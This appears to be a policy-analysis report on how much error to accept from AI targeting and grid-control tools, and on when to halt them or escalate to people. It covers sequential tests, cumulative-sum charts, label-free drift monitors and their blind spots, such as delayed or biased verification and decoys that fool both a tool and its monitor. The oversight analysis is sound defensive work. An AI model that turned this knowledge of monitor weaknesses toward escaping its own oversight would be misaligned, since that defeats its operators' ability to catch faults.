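During a missile attack, halting an air-defence system needlessly could kill as many people as leaving a faulty one on. If each mistake would cause 20 deaths on average, the crew should keep the system on until a fault is more likely than not. Once the attack ends, a needless halt does almost no harm, but a faulty system might still fire on friendly aircraft overhead, so the crew should halt it on a slight suspicion of a fault. One battery therefore needs at least two thresholds for halting, and a rule for when to switch between them.

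The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also treats air defence differently. It exempts some weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend bases, vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covers only weapons that target objects, such as incoming missiles, not people. It applies where *H* is likely to be high, and the restriction to objects helps to keep *F* down, although the directive does not present this as a calculation of costs.

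The cost rule requires *H* and *F* to be in the same unit, so someone has to decide how many postponed strikes are as bad as one dead civilian. Most officers would understandably prefer not to write that number down, but they make the comparison implicitly whenever they choose to keep a doubtful tool running.

The result also depends on whose losses the commander counts. If the true value of *F* is 99*H* but a commander weighs foreign civilians so lightly that *F* seems only a tenth as large, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. Commanders may not notice they are doing this, which is a good reason for someone outside the unit to set the values beforehand.

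### Comparing AI with people

Accepting an AI tool once it makes errors no more often than people do rests on several assumptions that often fail in targeting. Many people would use this standard to avoid these calculations.

Deciding how much error is acceptable first requires knowing how often people are wrong. In the best public comparison, a test Bloomberg reported in 2024, Army analysts clearly outperformed Maven. But investigators have visited so few strike sites in war that nobody has a reliable wartime error rate for human targeting staff, with or without AI.

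To compare human and AI error rates, the errors also have to be of the same kind. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for military AI largely because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A tired analyst may mistake one bus for a missile launcher, and a colleague may catch the mistake. A model that makes the same mistake may repeat it for every bus of that shape, in every headquarters that uses the model. An officer who has worked with analysts for years knows roughly when to doubt them, but may not know when to doubt the model.

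The benchmark also depends on the number of decisions staying the same. If human staff carry out 100 strikes with an error rate of 10%, they wrongly attack 10 homes or vehicles. If an AI tool halves the error rate to 5% but lets them carry out 1,000 strikes, they wrongly attack 50.

Finally, an error rate counts every mistake equally, whether the missile hits an empty truck or a full school. Even a measure of total harm can leave out how the harm is distributed, which people also care about. Starr observed that, on one common view, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same. On this view, an army that spread its errors widely would do less harm than one that repeatedly bombed the same village, even if their error rates were identical.

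Still, the benchmark has a serious defence. War involves mistakes whether or not anyone uses AI, and a commander who rejects the more accurate method will kill more people by mistake for each real target destroyed. If an air force is set on destroying 950 real targets, human staff with an error rate of 10% will need about 1,056 strikes and hit 106 wrong targets. The AI tool, with an error rate of 5%, will need 1,000 strikes and hit 50 wrong targets. Anyone who insists on the human staff has to justify the 56 extra errors.

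How much error is acceptable depends heavily on whether the tool helps an air force work through a fixed list of targets or makes the list longer. US officials credit Maven with helping US forces strike so many targets in Iran, but they have not published an estimate of how many those forces would have struck without it. Extra strikes might shorten a war and save lives, but a lower error rate does not show that they do.

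Khlaaf and Myers West would judge military AI by the standards that engineers use for other dangerous systems, such as safety integrity levels, which rate protective functions by how often they fail when needed. The lowest level allows a failure rate of 1% to 10%, and the highest allows at most 0.01%. Lavender's reported error rate of 10% would barely reach the lowest level. The comparison is loose, since choosing a target is not a protective function. The Army analysts in Bloomberg's report, with an error rate of 16%, would not have reached even the lowest level. A strict engineering standard can therefore show that a method is dangerous without showing that the alternative is safer.

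Human performance is more useful as a minimum standard than as a sufficient one. A headquarters could refuse any tool that does worse than its own analysts on the same images, including the hardest ones, and also cap the total number of expected errors. If strikes based on the analysts' work produced about ten errors a month, a tool with a 5% error rate would reach that number after about 200 strikes. A senior commander would then have to decide whether further strikes were worth further errors.

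### Proportionality and numerical limits

The law of war sets no such cap. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the principle, which lawyers call proportionality.

A fixed limit on civilian deaths fits the proportionality test badly because the military advantage differs from one target to the next. Ten expected civilian deaths might be excessive in an attack on a supply truck but lawful in an attack on a launcher about to fire at a city. An hour later, when the launcher has used up its missiles, the same ten deaths might be excessive. The law also judges commanders by what they could reasonably have known beforehand, so a strike with terrible results may still have been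 lawful.

Misidentification makes the test harder to apply. A tool might give a 90% probability that a house is an enemy command post and a 10% probability that it is only the home of a family of six. A commander could multiply six by 10%, get 0.6 expected civilian deaths and conclude that the harm is small. This figure obscures the one-in-ten chance of attacking a house with no military value. A separate rule requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but it does not specify how sure they must be.

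There is still a good case for numerical limits on the tools. A lawyer who reviews strikes one at a time cannot see that a tool has been wrong in 100 of the last 1,000 strikes. Koessler and colleagues, who write about the most advanced general-purpose AI, argue that setting limits in advance also prevents motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable and makes people act on their own estimates. Both effects would be useful in a headquarters where everyone wants the next strike to go ahead.

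Other industries set such limits even though lives are at stake. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation standard under which failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million a year. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

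Two limits would also suit a targeting tool. A unit could use the tool normally while its error rate stayed below 2%, require a second analyst between 2% and 5%, and halt it above 5%. The limits could also vary by place. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, and a headquarters could require more certainty in a town than in open desert.

Numerical limits can do harm if people treat them as permission. Armed forces already use expected civilian deaths to decide who must approve a strike, and a planner may come to think that any number of deaths below the limit needs no justification. An error limit should therefore only add a restriction. A strike chosen with an accurate tool would still have to pass the legal test on its own facts.

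Koessler and colleagues also warn that a limit gives people an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A targeting staff could lower its error estimate by investigating fewer strikes, so a limit would need to include a minimum number of randomly chosen investigations.

Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would let risk limits inform decisions but not dictate them. They are writing about rare disasters, such as a biological weapons attack, for which there is very little data. A detector's error rate on labelled images is much easier to measure, so commanders have less reason to treat a limit on it as only advice.

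### The Pentagon's definition of failure

The Pentagon's general answer to how much error is acceptable is in the glossary of Directive 3000.09, which defines failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended. The definition includes failures due to human error, jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations. This breadth is useful for setting triggers to escalate, halt or change a system, because a unit cannot omit an error from its records on the grounds that the enemy caused it.

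Under the glossary's definition of minimising failures, developers must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". They do not have to achieve the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

It is reasonable to reject a standard of never engaging. Someone who would not accept a mistaken attack, whatever the benefit, is treating *F* as infinite in the cost rule. The threshold then falls to zero, and the commander would have to halt every weapon at once, including those without AI. An army that never fired would also fail to protect the people it is meant to defend.

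But the glossary gives no number for "acceptable levels" and doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable. It also doesn't explain what to do if a weapon can meet its mission objectives only with an unacceptable number of mistakes. A cautious tester would conclude that the weapon has failed, but a commander in a hurry might conclude that the acceptable level has to rise.

The directive also requires officials to verify, before a weapon that needs senior review enters formal development, that there are plans to test it to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". This follows the same logic as the cost rule, since a weapon that could do more damage needs stronger evidence that it works. The directive requires a senior official to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which could express this principle in numbers.

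Any such number would depend on what counts as an unintended engagement. The directive defines it as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. If an operator selects a school that a database lists as a barracks and the weapon hits it, a tester who checks only whether the weapon followed its orders would record a success, even though the operator surely never intended to attack a school. The Pentagon could remove the doubt by stating that a misidentified target counts as an unintended engagement, whoever selected it.

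### How grid planners price a blackout

Grid planners also accept some failures, but they publish how many. The traditional North American standard is to have enough generation that shortages force operators to disconnect customers on no more than one day in ten years, on average.

In 2013 the British government based its electricity reliability standard on a published estimate of what a blackout costs. The estimated value of lost load, the amount customers would pay to avoid losing a megawatt-hour of electricity, was about £17,000. An extra megawatt of generating capacity cost about £47,000 a year. At those prices, extra capacity is worth buying only if supply would otherwise fall short for more than about 2.8 hours a year (47,000 divided by 17,000). The government rounded this up to three hours a year.

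A grid operator can use the same kind of figure to decide when to halt an AI tool. Suppose an operator doubts its AI demand forecast, and switching to an older one would require 300 megawatts of extra reserve for a day at $10 per megawatt-hour. A needless switch would cost $72,000, which is *H*. If the AI forecast is faulty, relying on it carries a 1% chance of a two-hour shortage of 1,000 megawatts. A 2024 study for ERCOT put the value of lost load in Texas at roughly $35,000 per megawatt-hour, so the expected loss is $700,000. Subtracting the $72,000 that the operator saves by not switching leaves $628,000 for *F*. The operator should switch when the probability of a fault exceeds about 10%.

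These figures are averages. A lost megawatt-hour may be a nuisance to an office and fatal to someone who depends on a ventilator at home. In a count of shortages, one that lasts two hours also carries the same weight as one that lasts for days. After the winter storm of February 2021, in which Texas officially counted 246 deaths, the state's regulators adopted a standard that limits the length and size of shortages as well as their frequency. The planning standards also concern a lack of generation. They do not limit how often an AI controller may trip a line by mistake or start a cascade, so operators would have to set those limits separately.

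A published limit, even an imperfect one, gives people something to challenge. Customers can complain that three hours is too many, or that they are paying too much to avoid a fourth. An armed force cannot fully copy this process, because an enemy could exploit some of its limits and because the civilians harmed by its errors usually live in another country and have no vote. It could still publish how it sets its limits and show the limits themselves to legislators in private.

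### Has competition weakened the limits?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and armed forces are using a supposed arms race with China to justify looser limits on risk. They point out that the United States set strict safety limits for nuclear power during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. They also accuse AI developers of borrowing safety engineering terms while promising only that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining that phrase or giving a probability.

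The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has since supplied some strong evidence for the part about armed forces. In January 2026 it issued an AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the strategy's argument that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks" and said, "we are blowing up these barriers."

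Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes further than the evidence allows in arguing that the January strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment over the use of force. In July, Just Security still described that requirement as Pentagon policy under the directive.

Budgets and staffing may matter more than speeches. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives in its plan to reduce civilian harm, but then reversed some of that progress. It stopped funding a data platform due to enter use that October and lost or reassigned many of the staff. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian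 Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on similar losses at the department's civilian protection centre, which scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work.

None of this proves that competition caused the cuts. The Inspector General blames slow hiring, poor oversight and proposals to change the programme, and does not mention competition. No one can show that the Pentagon has raised its acceptable error rate, because it never published one, but the cuts have weakened its ability to measure the actual error rate. Military officials also told the Inspector General that losing the staff and money increases the risk to US personnel and missions, so the department may not be trading safety for effectiveness.

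The case against developers is more mixed. Khlaaf and Myers West rely mostly on the companies' policies and public arguments, and do not document a company relaxing a numerical limit to keep up with a rival. Anthropic, one of the companies they criticise, refused in its dispute with the Pentagon to let its model run fully autonomous weapons. The critics and the researchers who advise companies disagree less than their tone suggests about who should set limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues, like the critics, think regulators have the best claim to do so, although they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime.

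Neither the Senate nor the House version of the defence bill is known to contain a maximum error rate for AI. The Senate committee's draft would set criteria for testing and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the House version would require guidelines for AI that supports target development or recommends engagements.

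Competition can justify accepting more risk. In the cost rule, an enemy who gains from every delay raises *H*, and a higher *H* justifies a higher threshold. But the argument has to be about the particular halt being considered. Falling years behind China in military AI might do the United States great harm, but taking one targeting tool out of use for a day to check its records would hardly affect that race. A commander who cites the harm of falling behind to justify skipping the check is using the wrong value for *H*.

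## How quickly a deviation can be detected

Staff may take weeks to discover that an AI system has passed its error limit. A few mistakes in a row can be bad luck, so staff who want to be sure will wait for more evidence while a faulty system stays in use. Staff who act on less evidence will find faults sooner but will also halt more systems that were working properly. With a given amount of evidence, staff can reduce false alarms, missed failures or delay only by accepting more of the others. The best balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, but staff can calculate in advance the false alarms, missed failures and delay to expect from each choice.

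*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with a simulated stream of measurements. The average rises slightly after the 500th measurement, too little for anyone to see on a graph, and the monitor raises an alarm 60 measurements later. With half the threshold, it would have detected the rise much sooner but also raised a false alarm at the 112th measurement.

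### Wald's test for a targeting tool

Suppose an air force approved a targeting tool at an error rate of 5% and must halt it if the rate reaches 10%. The air force accepts a 5% risk of halting a sound tool and a 10% risk of clearing a faulty one. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for this kind of decision in the 1940s. Staff review the evidence after every verified outcome (a recommendation that investigators have found to be right or wrong) and stop testing as soon as they have enough to decide whether to halt or clear the tool.

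They keep a score that starts at zero. A wrong recommendation is twice as likely from a tool with a 10% error rate as from one with a 5% rate, so each wrong one adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. A correct recommendation is slightly less likely from the worse tool (90% against 95%), so each correct one subtracts 0.054. After each outcome, staff do one of three things:

- If the score has reached 2.89, they halt the tool. The results are then at least 18 times as likely from a tool with a 10% error rate as from one with a 5% rate. The figure of 18 is the chance of halting a faulty tool (90%) divided by the chance of halting a sound one (5%).
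- If the score has fallen to −2.25, they clear the tool. The results are then at least 9.5 times as likely from the sound tool (95% divided by 10%).
- Otherwise they verify another recommendation.

Staff would halt the tool if its first five recommendations were all wrong, and clear it if its first 42 were all correct. Most records are more mixed. After 100 verified outcomes, staff would halt the tool if it had made 12 or more errors, clear it if it had made four or fewer, and carry on if the number was in between.

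On average, the test needs about 119 verified outcomes if the error rate is still 5% and about 115 if it has risen to 10%, while a test that fixed the number of outcomes in advance would need about 220. The averages come from standard formulas, which *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) uses as a benchmark for medical trials. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) found a similar saving when comparing rates of 50% and 60%, with Wald's test needing about 138 observations on average and a fixed test needing 280.

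*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) recounts Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz's proof that no test with equally small risks of error needs fewer observations on average than Wald's sequential test, whether the tool is sound or faulty. The air force therefore cannot get a much faster answer by using a better statistical test. It would have to accept greater risks of error or verify more recommendations.

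The number of verified outcomes staff need also depends on how far the error rate has risen. If it jumped to 20%, they would need only about 30. They would need the most, about 170 on average, if it were near 7%, where the evidence favours neither decision.

### What could happen in the meantime

If investigators verify only one recommendation in 20, they will have 115 verified outcomes after about 2,300 recommendations. That would take almost a week at 340 targets a day, the average that US officials gave for the war with Iran, and just over two days at the reported peak of 1,000 a day. Over those 2,300 recommendations, a tool with a 10% error rate would make about 230 wrong ones, 115 more than at the approved rate. Analysts might reject some of them, but nobody would yet have the evidence to halt the tool.

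These figures assume that investigators learn the truth immediately. If each verification took 30 days, staff would halt the tool about 37 days after it deteriorated. The US campaign lasted 38 days by the officials' count, so a tool that was faulty from the start would have stayed in use for almost all of it. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation of a mental-health classifier. A detector raised an alarm shortly after the classifier began to get worse when outcomes were available immediately, but raised none before the simulation ended when they arrived a month late.

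Verifying more recommendations helps a great deal with the first problem. If investigators checked one in four, they would reach 115 verified outcomes after 460 recommendations, of which about 46 would be wrong. More checking would do little about a 30-day delay, so an air force that cannot verify strikes quickly has to find evidence that doesn't depend on verifying them.

### Cumulative-sum charts for a grid forecast

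Wald's test assumes that the error rate stays constant. A demand forecast that starts to drift after working for months breaks this assumption. Its good record has lowered the score, which has to climb back before the test can detect the drift. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this delay by never letting the score fall below zero.

Suppose a grid has 50 gigawatts of demand and its demand forecast is right on average. The forecast's average error over a day has a standard deviation of about 500 megawatts. Engineers want to detect when the forecast becomes 500 megawatts too high, a bias of 1% that is too small to cross a 3% threshold on its own. Each day they add the day's average error to a running score, subtract 250 megawatts (half the bias they want to detect) and replace any negative score with zero.

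The score starts at zero. Each day it changes by the forecast error in megawatts minus 250, but it cannot fall below zero. While the forecast is sound, the subtraction keeps pulling the score back towards zero. For example, errors of 600, 100 and −400 megawatts on the first three days would give scores of 350, 200 and zero. If the forecast becomes 500 megawatts too high, the score rises by 250 a day on average and reaches a threshold of 2,500 in about ten days.

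Engineers describe such a chart by two averages. The average time to a false alarm is how long the chart runs before it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. The average time to detection runs from the change to the alarm. If daily errors are independent and follow the normal bell curve, the example gives these values:

| Threshold (megawatts) | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a 500-megawatt bias |
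|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 118 days | 6 days |
| 2,000 | 335 days | 8 days |
| 2,500 | 930 days | 10 days |
| 3,000 | 2,550 days | 12 days |

Each step down the table adds about two days to the detection delay and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. A rule applied to each day separately would take about 52 days to detect the same bias if its false alarms were as rare as the 2,500-megawatt chart's.

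Smaller changes take much longer to find. Xie and colleagues report that, in general, the shortest achievable delay when false alarms are rare is roughly the logarithm of the average time to a false alarm, divided by a measure of how different the data look after the change. With normally distributed errors, halving the bias roughly quadruples the delay. The chart with a threshold of 2,500 would take about 38 days to find a bias of 250 megawatts. If the bias grew by 10 megawatts a day, perhaps because households were installing solar panels, the alarm would come after roughly 40 days, when the forecast was about 400 megawatts too high.

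Forecast errors tend to persist, so a forecast that is too high today will probably be too high tomorrow. Nikseresht (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*, shows that detectors that ignore this persistence raise false alarms. Nikseresht's own detector accounts for it and guarantees a minimum average time to a false alarm, provided that the errors fit the assumed statistical model, but it takes longer to detect real changes. Nikseresht also proves that the extra squared error that builds up before an alarm does not depend on the size of the shift, since a smaller shift takes longer to detect but adds less error each day.

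Engineers should chart the forecast's errors rather than demand itself, because demand rises and falls with the hour and season even when nothing is wrong. *Statistical monitoring of European cross-border physical electricity flows* (2023) takes this approach and squares the errors so that its chart can also detect when they become more scattered without becoming biased.

Hoseinpour, Shekhar and Dvorkin (2026), in *Outage Identification from Electricity Market Data*, tested a chart on a harder problem, detecting a failed power line from public data alone. They simulated electricity prices every five minutes on a small grid. With a low threshold, the median delay was 16 readings, or 1.3 hours, but 47% of the runs had a false alarm before the line failed. With the highest threshold they tried, no run had a false alarm before the failure, but the median delay was 7.7 hours. A grid operator would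 know about a lost line within seconds from its own instruments, so a method like this is more useful to traders. The method assumes that the user knows what each generator costs to run.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor can be accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose an AI tool recommends grid settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. Suppose also that its monitor catches 99% of the dangerous recommendations and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones.

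The system makes 10,000 recommendations in about five weeks, and one of them is dangerous. The monitor will almost certainly flag it, but will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 sound ones. Only about 1% of the alarms are therefore genuine, and the control room gets about three false alarms a day. Dispatchers may have learned to dismiss the alarms by the time a real one arrives.

Raising the share of faults that the monitor catches from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are genuine, since nearly all the alarms come from sound recommendations. The control room needs a way to rule out false alarms. A second check that was just as accurate and made its mistakes independently would leave only one of the 100 false alarms, and about half of the remaining alarms would be genuine. A physics-based simulation might serve as this check. A second neural network trained on the same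 data probably would not work, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

For lasting faults, the control room could instead wait for three flags in a row, which would add only ten minutes. Like the three-hour window for a demand forecast, this would screen out isolated false flags but not a series of them. It would also miss a single dangerous recommendation between sound ones.

The response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. Three false alarms a day would take up half an hour of a dispatcher's time if each required a ten-minute check of one recommendation. If each instead halted the tool until an engineer had inspected it, the tool would rarely be in use.

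### Failures too rare to count

All these methods depend on counting errors, but an AI controller that causes a blackout might do so only once in its lifetime, and its owner can't wait for a second one to confirm the pattern.

A long record without failures is weaker evidence than it seems. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) uses this expression as the basis of an exact test for events that have never occurred. Setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for *p* shows that, after *n* trials with no failures, the owner can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

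If a tool makes 288 decisions a day, a year without a blackout shows that it probably causes one in fewer than one in 35,000 decisions. But a rate of one in 35,000 would mean three blackouts a year. By the same method, it would take 300 years without a blackout to show that the tool probably causes fewer than one a century. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) quotes the term "ultra-high reliability" for requirements like this, which operation alone cannot feasibly demonstrate.

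After one failure in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the owner needs almost 60% more trials to support the same claim than with no failures.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble future use. Thousands of decisions in a mild spring are nearly the same test repeated, and they reveal little about how a system will perform in a winter storm. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a safety system for a nuclear power plant and concludes that assuming independence can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) identifies cases in which a record with no failures should inspire less confidence than a record with a few, because a perfect record can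 be a sign that the tests were too alike to reveal much.

### Evidence that does not wait for a disaster

Near misses are more common than disasters, so staff can detect a change in their rate sooner. A grid operator could record each time a dispatcher or a simulation stopped an AI switching plan that would have overloaded a line. If a control room normally has one near miss a month, four or more in one month would occur by chance only about once in 50 months, which would be a good reason to investigate. A military headquarters could do the same with strikes cancelled because the target turned out to be civilian.

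The count of near misses depends on people reporting honestly, and it can rise just because a new supervisor encourages reporting. It also covers only the errors that a safeguard caught. If analysts never notice a certain kind of mistake, it will go unrecorded unless it causes a disaster. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) add in *Assured Autonomy* that organisations learn from near misses by tracing their causes, which is hard when the system is a black box.

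Engineers can run millions of trials in simulation, which they cannot do in operation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that engineers may be able to test a complete system sufficiently if they can automate the tests or have strong grounds to trust a realistic simulation. Three million simulated decisions without a failure would put an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate, but only for situations like those in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out one real situation in 1,000 and the tool fails in all of those, the true failure rate is one in 1,000, however many simulations engineers run.

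The templates also describe a method that combines test results with the confidence engineers already had in a system because of its design. If that prior confidence is strong, the method can reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. Strong prior confidence is reasonable for a protective relay but harder to justify for a neural network.

Testing the tool on images with known answers is probably the best way to detect deviations in targeting sooner. Staff could photograph their own vehicles and decoys in the area of operations, mix the images with the tool's normal inputs and compare its answers with the truth. With 100 such images a day, Wald's test would usually give a result in a day or two, compared with weeks or months for investigations of strikes. Staff would also learn how many launchers the tool misses.

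Operators would have to mark the test images securely, so that no one attacked a vehicle shown in one, and keep adding new images, because an old set would not contain the enemy's latest camouflage. The approved error rate would also have to come from comparable tests. Even then, the images would test only the detector, so they would not have revealed the outdated record that led to the strike on the school in Minab.

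A safety case can help find faults outside the model. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument rests on specific claims, and for each one staff can choose an indicator that would show when it stops being true. For a targeting tool, they could check the claim that its records are current by tracking the share of recommendations based on records that nobody has checked for 90 days. For a grid tool, they could check the claim that a dispatcher reviews each switching plan by tracking the time from when a plan appears to when it is approved. If the typical time fell to three seconds, the claim would be false, and the operator would know that day without waiting for a bad plan.

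Dai and colleagues propose that a system should gain autonomy only when each aspect of its safety has a measurable signal, an action set in advance and a person responsible for escalation. This would turn the indicators of a safety case into nearly complete triggers. Their conceptual article doesn't test the idea. The main weakness of this approach in practice would be that the list of safety claims could be incomplete, since no indicator would cover a danger that nobody thought to include.

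### Monitoring with few, late or no verified outcomes

Repeated checking raises the risk of a false alarm with many ordinary statistical tests. If staff ran a test with a 5% false-alarm risk on fresh data every day, they would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm about a sound tool within 30 days. Statistical methods called anytime-valid keep the total risk below a chosen level however often staff check. Unlike Wald's test, many of these methods do not require the user to specify the faulty tool's error rate.

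*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to settings with few verified outcomes. A second model predicts the correct answers for many unverified cases. The monitor estimates the current error rate from these predictions, then uses the few verified cases to correct for the second model's mistakes. It raises an alarm when the lowest plausible value of the current error rate exceeds the highest plausible value of the original rate by more than a set tolerance.

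In a test on increasingly noisy images, with one verified case for every 15 unverified ones, the true error rate passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the verified cases raised one at about step 800, and one that used no verified cases raised none during the test. The improvement is useful but modest. The researchers also allowed a false-alarm risk of 25%, which would be high for a tool that many units rely on.

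They describe their guarantee against false alarms as "assumption-free" because it holds for any kind of change, however poor the second model is. But the guarantee requires the verified cases to be a random sample of current ones, and the strikes that investigators can reach are not a random sample. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) makes the related point that staff avoid this bias if they choose which cases to audit without regard to the data.

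A similar condition applies when outcomes are reported late. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves for one such method that delay slows detection without breaking the guarantee, provided that the delay is unrelated to whether the outcome was good or bad. In war the two are often related, because investigators can quickly confirm a hit on a launcher in open desert but may need months to establish who died in a city. The first results will therefore probably make the tool look better than it is.

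Some methods need no verified outcomes after deployment. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict which cases the first will get badly wrong, then raise an alarm when the share of such cases rises. The guarantee holds only if the second model wrongly flags good cases no more often in use than in its original tests. On US census data from different states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also offers a guarantee only under assumptions about how the data change. Zhang and colleagues object that users can hardly check the assumptions behind label-free methods. An enemy's new decoy could easily fool both the targeting tool and the model meant to predict its errors.

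Estimating a model's error, even imperfectly, seems to work better than looking for unfamiliar inputs. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared the two on a model for radio communications. A monitor that estimated the error raised an alarm in 82% of harmful periods and 9% of harmless ones. A monitor that looked for changes in the inputs raised an alarm in 38% of harmful periods and 31% of harmless ones, hardly better than chance. *WATCH* (2025) describes a method that adapts to mild changes in the inputs to reduce such false alarms.

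Detecting a change that leaves the inputs looking the same requires some information about outcomes. Solozobov confirmed this in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), using about 590,000 card transactions. Indirect indicators detected every simulated change in the inputs but missed the changes in which fraud took a new form while the transactions looked the same.

The monitors of Zhang and Amoukou also average the error since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a sudden fault. If a tool erred in 5% of its first 1,000 cases and 10% of cases after that, its overall average would take another 1,000 cases to reach 7.5%. A cumulative-sum chart, or an average over recent cases only, would react much sooner.

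*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence from recent cases that a system is accurate enough to keep working normally. The highest plausible value of its current error rate must be below the limit. Otherwise, the system hands cases over to a fallback and escalates. In tests on image collections and artificial data, it almost never ran without the fallback while its error rate was above the limit. Staff would need to verify a fairly large random sample of recent cases. Five errors in 100 verified cases, for example, would not be enough to show that the error rate was below 10%, because the upper bound at 95% confidence is 10.2%.

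This rule would halt many sound tools for lack of evidence, which could do serious harm during an attack. But it would remove a perverse feature of ordinary alarms, which don't go off when nobody investigates. A headquarters that verified none of its strikes could not show that its targeting tool was within the limit, and would have to stop using it.

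## Escalation to a human decision-maker

Escalation helps only if the person who receives the decision has authority, information, time or independence that the sender lacks. Independence here means not having relied on the same tool and data.

Suppose a targeting officer doubts an AI tool's recommendation to strike a warehouse and refers it to a colonel. If the colonel looks at the same screen and must answer within the same minute, the referral may add little beyond formal approval. The colonel's greater authority helps if the officer doubts whether destroying the warehouse is worth the risk to the flats next door, but it helps much less if the officer doubts that the building is a warehouse. To settle that, the officer needs someone with a newer image, an analyst who has not seen the tool's answer, or permission to wait until morning.

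An escalation trigger should send questions about acceptable harm up the chain of command and questions of fact to whoever can check them, even someone junior. When FirstEnergy's alarms failed in 2003, the operators needed to talk to the computer staff, who knew that a server had gone down, more than to a senior manager.

### The casualty cut-off

The best-established trigger for escalation in US targeting is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If a strike is expected to cause more civilian casualties than this number, a more senior official must approve it.

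The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out how analysts make the estimate. They first check whether the weapon's effects would reach any civilian buildings. If so, they look for ways to avoid the harm, such as a different weapon or a delayed fuse that buries the bomb before it explodes. If some risk remains, they estimate the casualties in each building by multiplying three numbers:

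- the floor area within reach of the weapon, in thousands of square feet
- the number of people usually present per thousand square feet in that type of building
- a casualty factor of 1 or 0.25, which depends mainly on the weapon and how close the building is

They add up the results and round up to a whole number. Suppose a strike would affect 3,000 square feet of a block of flats at the edge of the weapon's reach, where the factor is 0.25. If the flats hold four people per thousand square feet at night and one by day, the estimate is three casualties at night (3 × 4 × 0.25) and one by day (0.75, rounded up). With a cut-off of one, the commander could attack by day without asking anyone. If the estimate exceeded the cut-off at every available time, the decision would go to the Defense Secretary or the President, unless they had delegated it.

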